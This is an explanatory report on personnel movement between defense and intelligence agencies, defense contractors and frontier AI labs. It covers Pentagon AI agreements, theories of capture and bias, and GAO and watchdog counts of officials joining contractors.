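# The revolving door between national-security agencies, frontier AI labs and defense contractors

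## What the revolving door is, and who moves through it

The revolving door is the movement of people between government and the companies it buys from, regulates or advises. A general who joins a missile maker after retiring has gone through it, and so has a software executive who takes over a defense ministry's technology office. Most ministries that deal with industry have some version of it. Defense probably has more of it than most, because the state is often the only lawful customer for what the companies make, so people who know the trade can work for the state or its suppliers but almost nowhere else.

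Since 2024, frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have become part of the revolving door. These labs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They have hired from the Pentagon and the intelligence services, some of their own people have taken government roles, and several of the labs now sell to the military.

Movement through the revolving door would matter most if a government directed and paid for a program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does most intellectual work as well as skilled people do. Would officials who came from the labs, or hoped to work for them, make different decisions in such a program than officials without those ties? If so, which rules on jobs, shares and contacts would reduce the difference?

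Few people who study the revolving door want to stop it altogether. In *Post-Public Employment*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which compares how its mostly rich member countries govern, credits the movement with livelier labor markets and wider skills. It also warns that former officials may misuse commercially sensitive information or privileged access, for instance by lobbying the institution they have just left. The risk grows as a country moves from a career civil service toward one that recruits for particular positions. The United States, where each new president brings in new appointees to run the Pentagon, has moved far in that direction.

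### Four forms

Most discussion of the revolving door is about people who leave government for a company. One recent example is Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense who now leads national security strategic initiatives at OpenAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

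People also enter government from companies, and Compliance Week, a trade publication for corporate compliance staff, complains that critics of the revolving door tend to forget them. Its example comes from British rail. HS2, the taxpayer-owned company building a high-speed line, lost a main contractor amid allegations of conflicts of interest involving the American engineering firm CH2M. (HS2 revoked the contract, according to reports; CH2M announced that it had given up the £170 million job.)

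Some people move back and forth several times. Mike McConnell directed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, under Presidents George H. W. Bush and Clinton. He retired from the Navy as a vice admiral in 1996 and joined Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm with a large government business, where he rose to senior vice president. In 2006 President George W. Bush asked him to become Director of National Intelligence, the official who oversees all the American intelligence services, and he left the firm. He returned in 2009, when Booz Allen announced in a press release that he would lead its national security business. He was promoted there in 2011, according to *Mike McConnell*, a short biography from George Mason University.

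According to the same biography, the intelligence services under McConnell had more than 100,000 people and a yearly budget above $50 billion, and he persuaded two presidents and Congress to spend a further $17 billion on cyber security. Fortune (2016) reported that Booz Allen earns billions of dollars a year from contracts with those services. Neither account of his career suggests that he steered money to the firm, but a press release and a university profile would be unlikely to mention it. He did have the opportunity, since he twice held high office over agencies that buy from the firm and each time went from that office to the firm.

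The remaining form is serving the government while still tied to a company by a salary, shares, or a promise of the old job back. McConnell's return also touches on this form. The firm's release announcing his return said President Obama had asked him to sit on the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the president on intelligence. He therefore had an invitation to advise the government as he took charge of selling to it.

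These forms differ in when the private stake arises. An official who hopes to leave for a company has a stake in a future job there. One who came from a company brings old loyalties or the habit of seeing problems as her former colleagues do. Someone who rotates has both, and someone who keeps a tie to a company while in office has a current stake in it. Each can bias decisions in its own way, and a rule that addresses one may not address the others. For example, a ban on taking certain jobs after leaving office does not cover shares an official holds while in office.

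### Conflict of interest, bribery and capture

An official scoring bids has a conflict of interest if one of them comes from a firm she would like to work for. This is true even if she scores every bid fairly, because the term describes her situation rather than her conduct. If the firm promises her a job in return for a good score and she agrees, that is bribery, an exchange of something valuable for an official act, and it is a crime even if the firm deserved the contract.

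Capture can happen without an official hoping for a job or making a bargain. An office that has spent twenty years hiring from the same few companies and losing staff to them may come to see its own needs as those companies see them. It may then decide in their favor by habit, without anyone there doing anything a prosecutor could charge.

A résumé and a financial disclosure form can be enough to establish a conflict of interest, but bribery requires proof of a bargain. Capture shows up only across many decisions, and establishing it requires ruling out the possibility that the favored companies made the best offers. Figures on how many officials changed employers, however large, therefore measure opportunities for bias, not biased decisions.

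American law restricts what officials can do after leaving government, partly to prevent the appearance of misconduct. *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that the rules bar activities that could *appear* to put government relationships to private use, such as a former official using old contacts to help a contractor at the government's expense. A violation can bring criminal or civil penalties even if no bribe was paid. The report also acknowledges that both sides benefit from the hiring, because the contractor gets the knowledge and skills the official built up in the department, and the department gets a contractor whose people are easier to talk to.

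### Who buys, who sells and who decides

The buyers are defense departments and intelligence services. The largest is the United States Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War. It awards contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

The largest companies on the selling side are the prime contractors, such as Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon, which lead weapons programs. Others, like Booz Allen, largely supply people, who can work deep inside an agency without ever becoming officials. Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA files to news organizations in 2013, had worked for Booz Allen. So had Harold Martin, who was arrested in 2016 over the theft of classified information while he was an NSA contractor.

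In fiscal year 2019, 34 contractors each had more than $500 million in Pentagon obligations (money the government has legally committed), and the top 16 accounted for 80 percent of the group's total, according to GAO. An official who leaves government but wants to stay in the field therefore has fairly few large employers to choose from, and may well have dealt with several of them.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) divides a purchase into three phases. In the first, officials define what the agency needs, plan the purchase and write the solicitation, the document that invites offers. In the second, they evaluate the offers, negotiate and choose. After the award, they monitor the company's work, administer the contract and close it out. A program manager is responsible for the project throughout, while a contracting officer has the authority to sign for the government.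 These officials are often mid-ranking. The acquisition officials in the 2021 audit were captains to colonels (and their naval equivalents) and civil servants of comparable grade. The generals, admirals and senior executives above them have more say over what the department wants.

Ordinary purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's common rulebook, which leaves much to officials' judgment. If the agency can describe its needs definitely, the contracting officer may set a fixed price at the outset; if not, the government may reimburse the company's costs, within limits. Officials can order common products from catalogs of approved vendors at prices already settled. Purchases can also begin with a company. GAO found cases in which companies brought AI capabilities to agencies that had no specific requirement for them. In such cases, a company's ability to get a meeting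 matters well before the agency has any bids to evaluate.

### Other transaction agreements

The AI labs came in by a different route, the other transaction agreement. This is an agreement for research or prototypes that is not a contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. In *Other Transaction (OT) Authority*, a Congressional Research Service report, Halchin (2011) noted that no statute or regulation defined the term. Congress gave NASA the power to make such agreements in 1958, and gave it to the Pentagon's advanced research agency in 1989, at first temporarily. It later extended the power to the whole Defense Department, for prototypes and production as well as research.

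The Federal Acquisition Regulation does not apply to these agreements, so the two sides start from what GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) calls a "blank sheet of paper". A specially trained agreements officer with a warrant to commit the government negotiates whatever terms seem right for the project. The agreements are meant to attract companies that would otherwise avoid defense work because of its accounting rules, slow pace or claims on their intellectual property.

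For a prototype, the Pentagon has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- at least one nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part;
- every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional contractor;
- government and industry share the cost in a specified way;
- a senior procurement executive approves the agreement because of exceptional circumstances.

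Large companies can count as nontraditional contractors. The auditors' table of the biggest recipients lists Microsoft as one, with $1.7 billion over four years.

The production work that follows a prototype may matter more than the prototype itself. If officials held a competition for the prototype agreement, and the prototype meets the agreement's terms for success, the Pentagon can give the same company the production work without a second competition. An early choice over a small sum, made under loose rules, can therefore determine who gets a much larger agreement. Microsoft received a ten-year production agreement this way, worth up to $21.9 billion, for an augmented-reality headset for soldiers. The Army later cut it back after technical trouble and delays.

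Pentagon commitments through these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 the secretary of defense made them the default for software programs, and in April a presidential order gave them preference more widely. The auditors worry that the agreements reduce cost oversight and accountability. They also found that the Pentagon does not track how many prototypes led to ordinary production contracts, which makes it hard to tell whether the flexibility is helping.

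### The agreements of July 2025

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025), though OpenAI had received its award a month earlier. The Decoder reported that all four were prototype other transaction agreements. Anthropic's models already ran on classified networks through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. OpenAI had banned "military and warfare" uses of its products until early 2024.

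The ceiling is a poor guide to the money. The Department of Defense committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI at signing, which is 1 percent of the headline figure, and the notice of Google's award in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) has the identical sum. At the end of March 2026 the entry for OpenAI on HigherGov, a site that republishes federal award records, still had about $2.0 million committed. The end date had moved back a year, to June 2027, and the potential value had gone up by one dollar. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted the deal with Pentagon technology contracts that have a huge headline number and guarantee only a sliver of it. On the department's own figures it looks like one of them. (Later work may run through other awards, not all of them public.)

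The buying office also stood to gain from the deal. It was created only in 2022, several of its key posts were empty after the change of administration, and there were rumors that the Pentagon would cut or merge it. Breaking Defense judged that managing a major contract would help the office survive. Rules about personal finances would not cover this kind of institutional interest.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. It draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. Besides building prototypes, the labs agreed to give feedback on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting frontier AI, brief officials on where the technology was heading, and forecast the risks of future models. In return, they could receive briefings on military operations and threats,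 and on the department's plans for future AI purchases. The labs would therefore advise the Pentagon on what to buy while also selling to it.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. Her point is fair, but companies would have this conflict even if no employee had ever moved between them and the government. The movement of people adds to it. For instance, under an amendment of February 27, 2026, OpenAI is to place engineers with military units, including combatant commands, to help government staff use its system.

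Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in the same month after refusing to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation on September 25 (Business Today, *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*, 2026), and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. By then the Pentagon had signed agreements with seven other companies for its classified networks, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026), and was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

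Anthropic had set up an 11-member advisory council for this market the previous August, including a former senator, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*. The council did not prevent the break. This one unusually public quarrel may not be representative of routine purchases, where officials have more room to favor a company unnoticed.

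## Five ways a job move can bias a decision

An official may favor a company in a routine purchase because they want something from it, owe it something, or think as its people do. Britain's Committee on Standards in Public Life, an ethics watchdog, lists three risks when officials leave for business, according to Transparency International UK's *Managing Revolving Door Risks in Westminster* (2023). Officials may seek a future job while still in office, benefit from privileged access afterwards, or use confidential information. People also move from companies into government, and some keep ties to them, so a decision can also be biased by a financial stake kept in a company or by a shared outlook.

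The five biases differ in whose judgment they affect and when, so each should leave a different trace in pay, contract and career records, though most of these traces are faint.

### Hope of a future job

An official can favor a possible future employer while she is still in government. She might write a requirement that suits one company, score its bid generously or overlook a late delivery because she wants the company to think well of her. This can happen even if the company has promised her nothing and doesn't know she is favoring it.

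An obvious check for bias is whether an official's future employer did unusually well at her agency in the year or two before she left, but an honest hire can produce the same pattern. Emery and Faccio (2025), who traced former officials into senior corporate jobs in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, point out that a company may hire an official to help carry out a contract it has just won. The check also misses officials who hoped for a job and never got one, though their decisions may have been just as biased.

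In *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) found evidence that US federal employees hold down their pay to protect their job prospects outside government. Senior employees whose salary reaches a threshold, $172,400 in 2021, may not contact their former agency on its business for a year after leaving. Payroll data on 22 million employees showed salaries bunched just under the threshold in 33 agencies, with people giving up $6,400 on average to stay below it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the securities regulator, was exempt from the rule until 2013, and the bunching there appears only from 2014. SEC attorneys above the threshold, whose outside prospects were now weaker, then stepped up their enforcement. Wirsching found in *Sorting for K Street* that congressional staff also keep their pay under a similar threshold, set by a 2007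 lobbying law.

This is good evidence that many officials protect their outside job prospects, and some evidence that they go easier on industry as a result. But the evidence comes from regulators and staffers, and an official choosing between two drone makers may behave differently.

### Access and inside knowledge

A departing official takes her contacts and her information with her. If she influences a decision through her contacts, the biased people are the colleagues who stayed behind. They take her call and give her argument more weight than a stranger's, perhaps because they respect her or want to please her, and perhaps without noticing. Former prime minister David Cameron could lobby the Chancellor directly for public loans to Greensill Capital, the finance company that employed him. His lobbying broke no rules, though it was unsuccessful.

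An advantage that comes from access begins after the hire, appears only at the official's old agency, and fades as her former colleagues leave. A similar advantage may exist in taxation. *The Revolving Door and Regulatory Enforcement* (Egerod, 2024) found that companies' tax rates fall when they hire former members of Congress.

Inside knowledge can skew a competition even when every evaluator is fair. Suppose an official who has seen the rivals' cost data joins one of the bidders. Her new employer prices its offer just below theirs, and the evaluators pick the cheapest. This advantage also begins after the hire, but it should be concentrated on the programs she worked on and show up as suspiciously well-judged bids. It should last even after everyone she knew in government has left, at least until the information is out of date.

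In practice, it is hard to separate the effect of what former officials know from the effect of whom they know. Emery and Faccio compare people who joined a company within two years of leaving an agency with people who joined later, typically around 14 years after leaving, whose information is old and whose contacts are likely gone. If only the recent leavers bring an advantage, it comes from current information or current contacts, but the comparison doesn't show which, and Emery and Faccio put both under one "knowledge" hypothesis. An advantage also doesn't prove harm. A former official may help a company get through bureaucracy, which could save the government money, or help it exploit the rules.

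The law is clearest in extreme cases. Insider dealing is a crime, while a memoir that reveals no secrets is usually harmless. Transparency International UK sees a gray area between them, in which companies hire people for their confidential knowledge of recent and upcoming policy.

### A stake kept in a company

An official who holds shares in a bidder, or still draws a salary from it, gains from a favorable decision whether or not she ever works there again. Her bias should end when the stake does. Bill Crothers, the British government's chief commercial officer, worked for Greensill for a couple of months while still a civil servant.

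A financial stake is the easiest source of bias to trace, at least where officials have to disclose their holdings. Favorable treatment should increase with the size of the stake and stop when the official sells. Emery and Faccio cite a 2022 study by Heese, which found that regulators were lenient toward German companies with serving regulators on their boards. A part-time adviser who owns company stock is in much the same position, though she may influence what an agency wants to buy without signing a contract.

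### Shared outlook

*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) examines why American bank regulators so often sided with the banks in the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Kwak accepts that some regulators may have wanted jobs on Wall Street and that others found the case for free markets persuasive, but he doubts that this explains everything. He attributes the rest to cultural capture, in which officials come to decide as the industry would like because they share its unspoken assumptions about the world.

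He describes three mechanisms. People trust those they see as members of their own group, even if the group is arbitrary. Swiss officers in training, for example, trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than other officers. People also defer to status. In one experiment, researchers awarded "stars" to some participants, supposedly for their trivia quiz results but in fact more or less at random, and other players offered more money to those with stars. Finally, people dislike disappointing those they see regularly.

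An official who has never worked in industry and doesn't plan to can pick up its outlook from colleagues who have worked there, or from years of meetings with the same contractors. This influence has no specific start date. As with any capture, the evidence would be many decisions that consistently favor industry, but that pattern may only mean that the industry was right.

In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that in most cases no one will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome. His best example is an email from the time of the SEC's investigation of a Goldman Sachs mortgage deal. In it, the head of the SEC's team on complex mortgage securities described the people the agency charged as mostly "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak reads this as sympathy for people like oneself. But he also says he cannot judge whether the SEC would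 have won the broader case that one of its lawyers wanted to bring, so the agency may have had a respectable reason for restraint.

The evidence is mixed on whether officials who came from industry favor it. Emery and Faccio report that Gormley (1979) linked commissioners from broadcasting to decisions that favored broadcasters at the Federal Communications Commission. Cohen (1986) found that commissioners' industry backgrounds explained little of how they voted there.

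Kwak expects cultural capture to be strongest where officials and industry people resemble each other and mix socially, where the industry has prestige and a purpose officials can believe in, and where the questions are too technical to settle on the merits. Frontier AI labs fit this description rather well, probably better than missile makers. The law article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds fast innovation and concentrated resources to the conditions that favor regulatory capture and treats AI as a prime example.

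### Does ambition make officials strict?

Some economists argue that the prospect of an industry job can also make officials tougher on companies. If companies hire former officials for their skill, going easy on them is a poor way for an ambitious official to get hired. In the model in Che (1995), *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, a regulator becomes more aggressive to show industry her skill. Her efforts to qualify for an industry job may also make her better at her current one. On this view, the revolving door can serve the government. The legal scholar David Zaring has argued that people should learn to live with it, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025).

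deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, tested the idea on 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil accounting cases. Lawyers who later joined firms that specialize in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher while in office. Moving from a middling firm to one at the 75th percentile of specialization went with 28 percent higher damages and a greater likelihood of criminal proceedings. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were neither softer nor harsher than the rest. There were some signs of leniency, for instance among future specialists based in Washington. The data also could not include the cases the SEC chose never to bring, which is where a favor would be easiest to hide.

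I would not apply this result to defense purchasing without an adjustment. A law firm does not pay the damages that its future partner wins at the SEC, and if anything, strict SEC enforcement brings the firm clients. But an acquisition official who bargains hard takes money from a company she may want to join, and there are only a few large ones. Some contractors may still value a tough negotiator enough to hire her. Whether ambition makes officials strict or lenient depends on whether the future employer is paying for competence or for goodwill.

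### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, an official must choose between bids A and B, and B is worth $10 million more to the public. She values a $1,000 gain to the public as much as $1 for herself, so choosing B is worth $10,000 to her.

Company A sometimes hires former officials. If she favors it, her chance of a job there rises by 2 percentage points, and the job would be worth $600,000 more to her than what she would otherwise earn. Favoring A is therefore worth 0.02 × $600,000, or $12,000, to her. She picks A for a private gain of $2,000, and the public loses $10 million.

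If there is also a 1 percent risk that she is caught and pays a $500,000 penalty, the expected cost is $5,000. That cuts the value of favoring A to $7,000, which makes B the better choice for her.

In general, she favors A when

(added chance of the job × value of the job) − (chance of a penalty × its size) > weight on public value × B's advantage.

Without the penalty, she chooses A whenever B's advantage is less than $12 million. With it, she still chooses A whenever the advantage is less than $7 million, so the penalty corrects this purchase but leaves many smaller distortions in place. Che's argument also applies. If an honest choice raised her chance of an equally good job elsewhere by 1 percentage point, choosing B would be worth $6,000 more to her, and she would choose it even without a penalty. Keeping shares in A can have a much larger effect. If she owned $5 million of them and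 the award raised their value by 1 percent, she would gain $50,000, enough to outweigh a public loss of almost $50 million.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues built a much more detailed model and fitted it to their payroll findings. In the model, doubling the chance that a lenient regulator gets caught halved leniency. It also reduced the number of people willing to work for the government by 4.1 percent, since part of the job's appeal had been the later jobs it led to. Extending the one-year restriction to two years reduced leniency by only 0.5 percent.

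My toy version leaves out the company's side. *Conscientious regulation and post-regulatory employment restrictions* (Brezis and Weiss, 1997) notes that a firm gains from offering such jobs only if the profit from lax treatment exceeds the extra wages. Company A has to find the habit worth paying for, or the 2 points disappear. The habit may be all it needs, because in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (DeChiara and Schwarz, 2023) the job channel works without any explicit deal, which leaves investigators little to find and makes ordinary anti-corruption policies ineffective. A 1 percent risk therefore looks too high. At one in ten thousand, the same penalty costs her an expected $50, and A wins again. *Legal Conflicts of Interest of the Revolving Door* (Brezis, 2017) argues that most of these job moves are probably lawful and distort the economy anyway, in which case there may be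 no offense to penalize.

The example also has one official deciding alone. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) argues that SEC staff have little room for private favors because they work together and their output passes through several levels of review. The paper sees the risk in the leaders who set the agenda. In a purchase, their equivalent would be whoever decides what the agency needs.

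The largest omission is shared outlook, because it involves no calculation. An official who has absorbed company A's view of the problem sincerely concludes that A's bid is better, despite B's $10 million advantage. Raising her weight on public value from 0.001 to 1 would not change her choice, because her error is in estimating that value. A penalty would not deter her either, because she does not think she is doing anything wrong. A rival's money might also fail to sway her. Kwak observes that an official who sides with a company out of self-interest would accept a better offer from someone else, while one who identifies with the company has trouble seeing where her preference came from.

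## How many defense officials go to work for contractors

The official in the worked example could hope for a job at company A because A sometimes hires officials like her. Finding out how often real contractors do this is hard, because no law requires the Pentagon to track where its officials go or contractors to list the ones they hire.

Congress once tried to get such lists. Under laws that began in 1969, certain former officials had to report contractor jobs for up to two years after leaving, and contractors had to report each year on the former officials they employed. GAO examined the system in several reports up to 1990, including a 1989 report subtitled *Processes Have Improved but Post-DOD Employment Reporting Still Low*, and found that too few people were filing. Congress repealed the requirements in the mid-1990s. GAO's later audits use tax records instead, so they do not depend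 on anyone filing these reports.

### What the tax records show

In 2019, 14 large contractors employed 1,718 of the 100,660 former Pentagon officials covered by a 2021 GAO audit, or 1.7 percent. They were 1,689 senior officials (generals, admirals and top civilian executives) and 98,971 mid-ranking acquisition officials, out of nearly 1.5 million people who left the department from 2014 through 2019. GAO matched the officials' Social Security numbers against pay records the contractors had sent to the tax authorities.

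Acquisition officials made up 94 percent of the 1,718 former officials, and more of them had been civilians (970) than military officers (646). The other 102 had been senior officials. Far fewer senior officials than acquisition officials had left, but about 6 percent of them went to one of the 14 companies, compared with 1.6 percent of the acquisition officials.

The 1.7 percent figure is a minimum. GAO excluded anyone already in the contractors' 2016 pay records to focus on recent hires. A colonel who retired in 2014 and joined Lockheed Martin in 2015 is counted in the 100,660 but not in the 1,718. The 1,718 also leaves out a colonel who joined in 2017 and quit in 2018, and one who works for an outside lobbying firm that Lockheed pays. The 100,660 includes people who retired for good, so the share would be higher among those who took another job.

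Former officials differ from other former Pentagon personnel in the kind of decisions they used to make, but they do not seem unusually likely to join these companies. GAO found that 2.5 percent of the other former personnel, or 35,314 people, worked at the same 14 contractors. The two rates may not be comparable, because GAO mentions the cutoff for earlier hires only in connection with the officials.

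Weapons makers did nearly all the hiring. Raytheon had 315 of the former officials, Northrop Grumman 289, General Dynamics 287 and Lockheed Martin 253. Four suppliers of commercial goods and services, including the drug distributors McKesson and AmerisourceBergen, had ten or fewer each. (GAO withholds exact numbers that small to protect taxpayers' privacy.)

The amount of Pentagon money a company receives explains little of this spread. BAE Systems and Atlantic Diving Supply, which sells off-the-shelf equipment, each had about $3.1 billion in Pentagon obligations in fiscal year 2019, yet BAE employed 108 of the former officials and Atlantic Diving Supply at most ten. Representatives of the commercial suppliers told GAO that they did not necessarily seek such people's expertise. This is consistent with contractors hiring former officials for their knowledge of how the Pentagon buys weapons,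 but equally consistent with hiring them for their influence, since a company selling standard products at catalog prices has less use for either.

GAO also asked the companies for their own lists. Ten supplied data, which showed 816 former officials, while tax records for the same ten companies showed 1,149. GAO could not reconcile the two figures because of limits on how it may use taxpayer information. The companies pointed to their record-keeping. A company's business units often store personnel data differently, and one contractor recorded that an employee had worked for the government but not for which agency. A company that does not know which employees are former officials will struggle to keep them off work the law bars them from doing.

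### Comparison with 2006

GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2008) used the same matching method and found 2,435 former senior and acquisition officials at 52 contractors in 2006. They were 6.9 percent of the 35,192 who had left since 2001. The headline figure for 2019 is much lower, but most of the apparent drop comes from changes in who was counted.

The 2008 audit included Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), Booz Allen and CACI, which largely sell services and staff. Those three employed 643 of the former officials, more than a quarter of the total, and none is among the 14 companies in the later audit. Booz Allen had 243 former officials and $1.2 billion in Pentagon awards, while Boeing had 91 and $18.3 billion. At the companies that appear in both audits, counting those that later merged together, the number of former officials rose from about 1,400 in 2006 to about 1,700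 in 2019. Some of that increase may come from other companies they bought between those years.

The number of departing senior and acquisition officials almost tripled between the two audits, although total departures from the Pentagon fell. GAO used the same grades both times, so the Pentagon may have started to label more jobs as acquisition work. That would lower the percentage who went to contractors even if contractors hired just as many people.

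The number of former senior officials at the big contractors does appear to have fallen. In 2006, seven weapons makers (Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin, L3, Raytheon, General Dynamics, BAE and Boeing) employed 253 of them. In 2019, all 14 companies in the audit employed 102. The big contractors may have lost interest in hiring generals, or generals may now prefer to advise smaller companies and run their own consulting firms, work that this kind of audit would miss.

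In 2008, GAO also examined whether former officials' new jobs were related to their old ones, which it did not do in 2021. It drew a random sample of 125 people from the contractors' lists and asked their employers for job histories. It estimated that at least 422 former officials could have been working on contracts that their old agency, office or command was responsible for, and that at least nine could have been working on the same contracts they had overseen or made decisions about.

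Both estimates apply only to the 1,263 people the contractors had identified, about half of those in the tax records. The 422 are a third of the 1,263. If the same share held for everyone in the tax records, the total would be around 800, but GAO did not check. The estimate of nine probably rests on very few people in the sample, so I would treat it as evidence that such cases exist, not as a measure of how common they are.

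The employers filled in the questionnaires themselves and had reason to be careful with their answers. They gave innocent explanations for the overlaps, saying that the cooling-off period had ended, that the person worked behind the scenes without contacting the old agency, or that the person was on a different project for the same service. For example, twenty former Navy officials in the sample were working on Navy contracts, but their employers said none of them was on a project they had been responsible for in the Navy. GAO had not designed the survey to catch violations and reported none.

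### The watchdogs' counts

Watchdog groups have no access to tax records, so they rely on press releases, lobbying registrations and LinkedIn profiles. They are therefore more likely to find prominent people in prominent jobs than a former contracting officer in a company's accounts department.

The Project On Government Oversight, a nonprofit that investigates federal agencies, published *Brass Parachutes* in 2018. The report lists 645 instances in which one of the 20 largest defense contractors had a former senior government official, military officer, member of Congress or senior congressional aide as a lobbyist, director or senior executive. The number of people is smaller, because a lobbyist with four of the contractors as clients counts four times. Many of these people never worked at the Pentagon.

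The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) found at least 380 high-ranking Pentagon officials and officers who had left since 2008 and gone to work for defense contractors, or on their behalf, within two years. A quarter of them went to the five largest contractors. POGO included officers from colonel (or Navy captain) upward and companies with at least $10 million a year in Pentagon contracts. It thinks the true numbers are higher because its sources depend largely on what companies and individuals choose to publish. It did not say how many people of those ranks had left in total, so its count doesn't show what share went to work for contractors.

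Nearly 90 percent of POGO's 645 instances were registered lobbyists. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in April 2023, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited a similar figure from an analysis by her staff, saying that 91 percent of the government employees whom top defense companies hire become registered lobbyists. That can't be true of everyone the companies hire, because GAO's 1,718 were overwhelmingly mid-ranking acquisition officials, and one weapons maker told the auditors that its employees with Pentagon experience tended to work in departments such as contracting and accounting. Warren's figure probably has the same origin as POGO's. A search among lobbyists, directors and senior executives will mostly find lobbyists, because companies have many more of them.

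Hartung and Fisher (2023), in *March of the Four-Stars*, studied a much smaller group: all 32 four-star generals and admirals, the highest rank in peacetime, who retired between June 2018 and July 2023. They found that 26 of them, or 81 percent, had gone to work for the arms industry. Hartung and Fisher wrote the report for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that, according to Stars and Stripes (2023), wants to restrain the military's role in American foreign policy.

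The study defines the arms industry broadly. Fifteen of the officers joined the boards of small or medium-sized contractors or advised them. Only five or six (the summary and the main text give different numbers) took a position with one of the ten largest. Others worked for consultancies, lobbying firms or investment firms with money in defense, and several did more than one of these.

Some of the classifications are debatable. Admiral Robert Burke is counted because he joined a personnel consultancy whose clients include the Navy and Lockheed Martin. General Robert Brown is counted because he runs the Association of the United States Army, which takes money from contractors and lobbies for Army spending, although Hartung and Fisher say they left out industry-funded advocacy groups. Without these two, the total would be 24 of 32, still three-quarters. General David Berger is counted as having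 no industry job, but he had retired only in the last month of the study.

The 1,718 people GAO counted were all hired by the contractors after 2016, so the average is closer to 600 a year, and most of them were not senior. Hartung and Fisher mistakenly describe them as senior officials who joined between 2014 and 2019, and put the average at over 300 a year.

### Why 1.7 percent and 81 percent can both be true

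| Count | Who left | Where they had to be working | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2008 | 35,192 senior and acquisition officials, 2001–2006 | 52 contractors in 2006, hired since 2004 | 2,435 (6.9%) |
| GAO, 2021 | 100,660 senior and acquisition officials, 2014–2019 | 14 contractors in 2019, hired since 2017 | 1,718 (1.7%) |
| Senior officials only, 2021 | 1,689 | Same as above | 102 (6.0%) |
| POGO, 2018 | Colonels and above, and civilian equivalents, since 2008 | Any contractor with $10 million a year, or on its behalf, within two years | At least 380 (no rate) |
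| Hartung and Fisher, 2023 | 32 four-star officers, 2018–2023 | Any arms company, consultancy, lobbying firm or investor | 26 (81%) |

Four-star officers are too few to affect GAO's percentage. Even if all 32 had gone to work for the 14 companies, they would have been 0.03 percent of the 100,660 people who left.

The rest of the gap comes partly from rank and partly from what counts as working for the industry. If only jobs at the ten largest contractors count, the share of four-star officers who joined the industry falls from 81 percent to between 16 and 19 percent, so most of the difference comes from the definition. GAO's figures are lower still, at 6 percent for senior officials and 1.6 percent for acquisition officials, which suggests that rank also matters. The comparison is rough because the lists of companies differ and GAO looked at a single year.

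Which figure matters depends on the decision in question. A contracting officer choosing between two bids belongs to the group with the low rate. Most top officers, who shape what the military wants to buy, later take some role in the industry. General John Murray, for instance, led Army Futures Command, which plans the Army's modernization, until he retired in December 2021. He then joined the boards of three defense technology companies. Nothing in his job history shows that he favored any of these companies while in office. But if the risk of bias lies mainly with the people who set the agenda, as Cox and Thomas argued about the SEC, the four-star figure deserves more attention than the 1.7 percent.

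### What the counts leave out

None of these studies covers the CIA or the other intelligence services outside the Pentagon. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, but GAO's 2008 breakdown groups all the defense agencies together, so it has no separate figure for the NSA.

Frontier AI labs are missing too, and repeating the audits under the same rules would not add them. GAO considers only companies with more than $500 million in Pentagon business in a year, and the July 2025 agreements were capped at $200 million each. The Pentagon had committed only $2 million under OpenAI's agreement, which is below even POGO's $10 million threshold, though other awards might meet it. For now, finding out how many security officials have joined the labs requires counting them by name.

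The GAO and POGO counts also exclude people who moved from industry to the Pentagon, though POGO called such moves a significant concern.

The counts also don't show how many former officials broke a rule. POGO says that the vast majority of the people it identified violated no law or regulation. Pentagon ethics officials told GAO of only a handful of reported violations by former department personnel in a decade, but the department's inspector general does not track how many allegations it receives or confirms. The small number of known cases could mean that violations are rare or that nobody is looking very hard for them. The Pentagon keeps a database of the ethics opinion letters it writes for departing officials, which would show where they planned to work, but POGO reported in 2018 that the department had never made it public.

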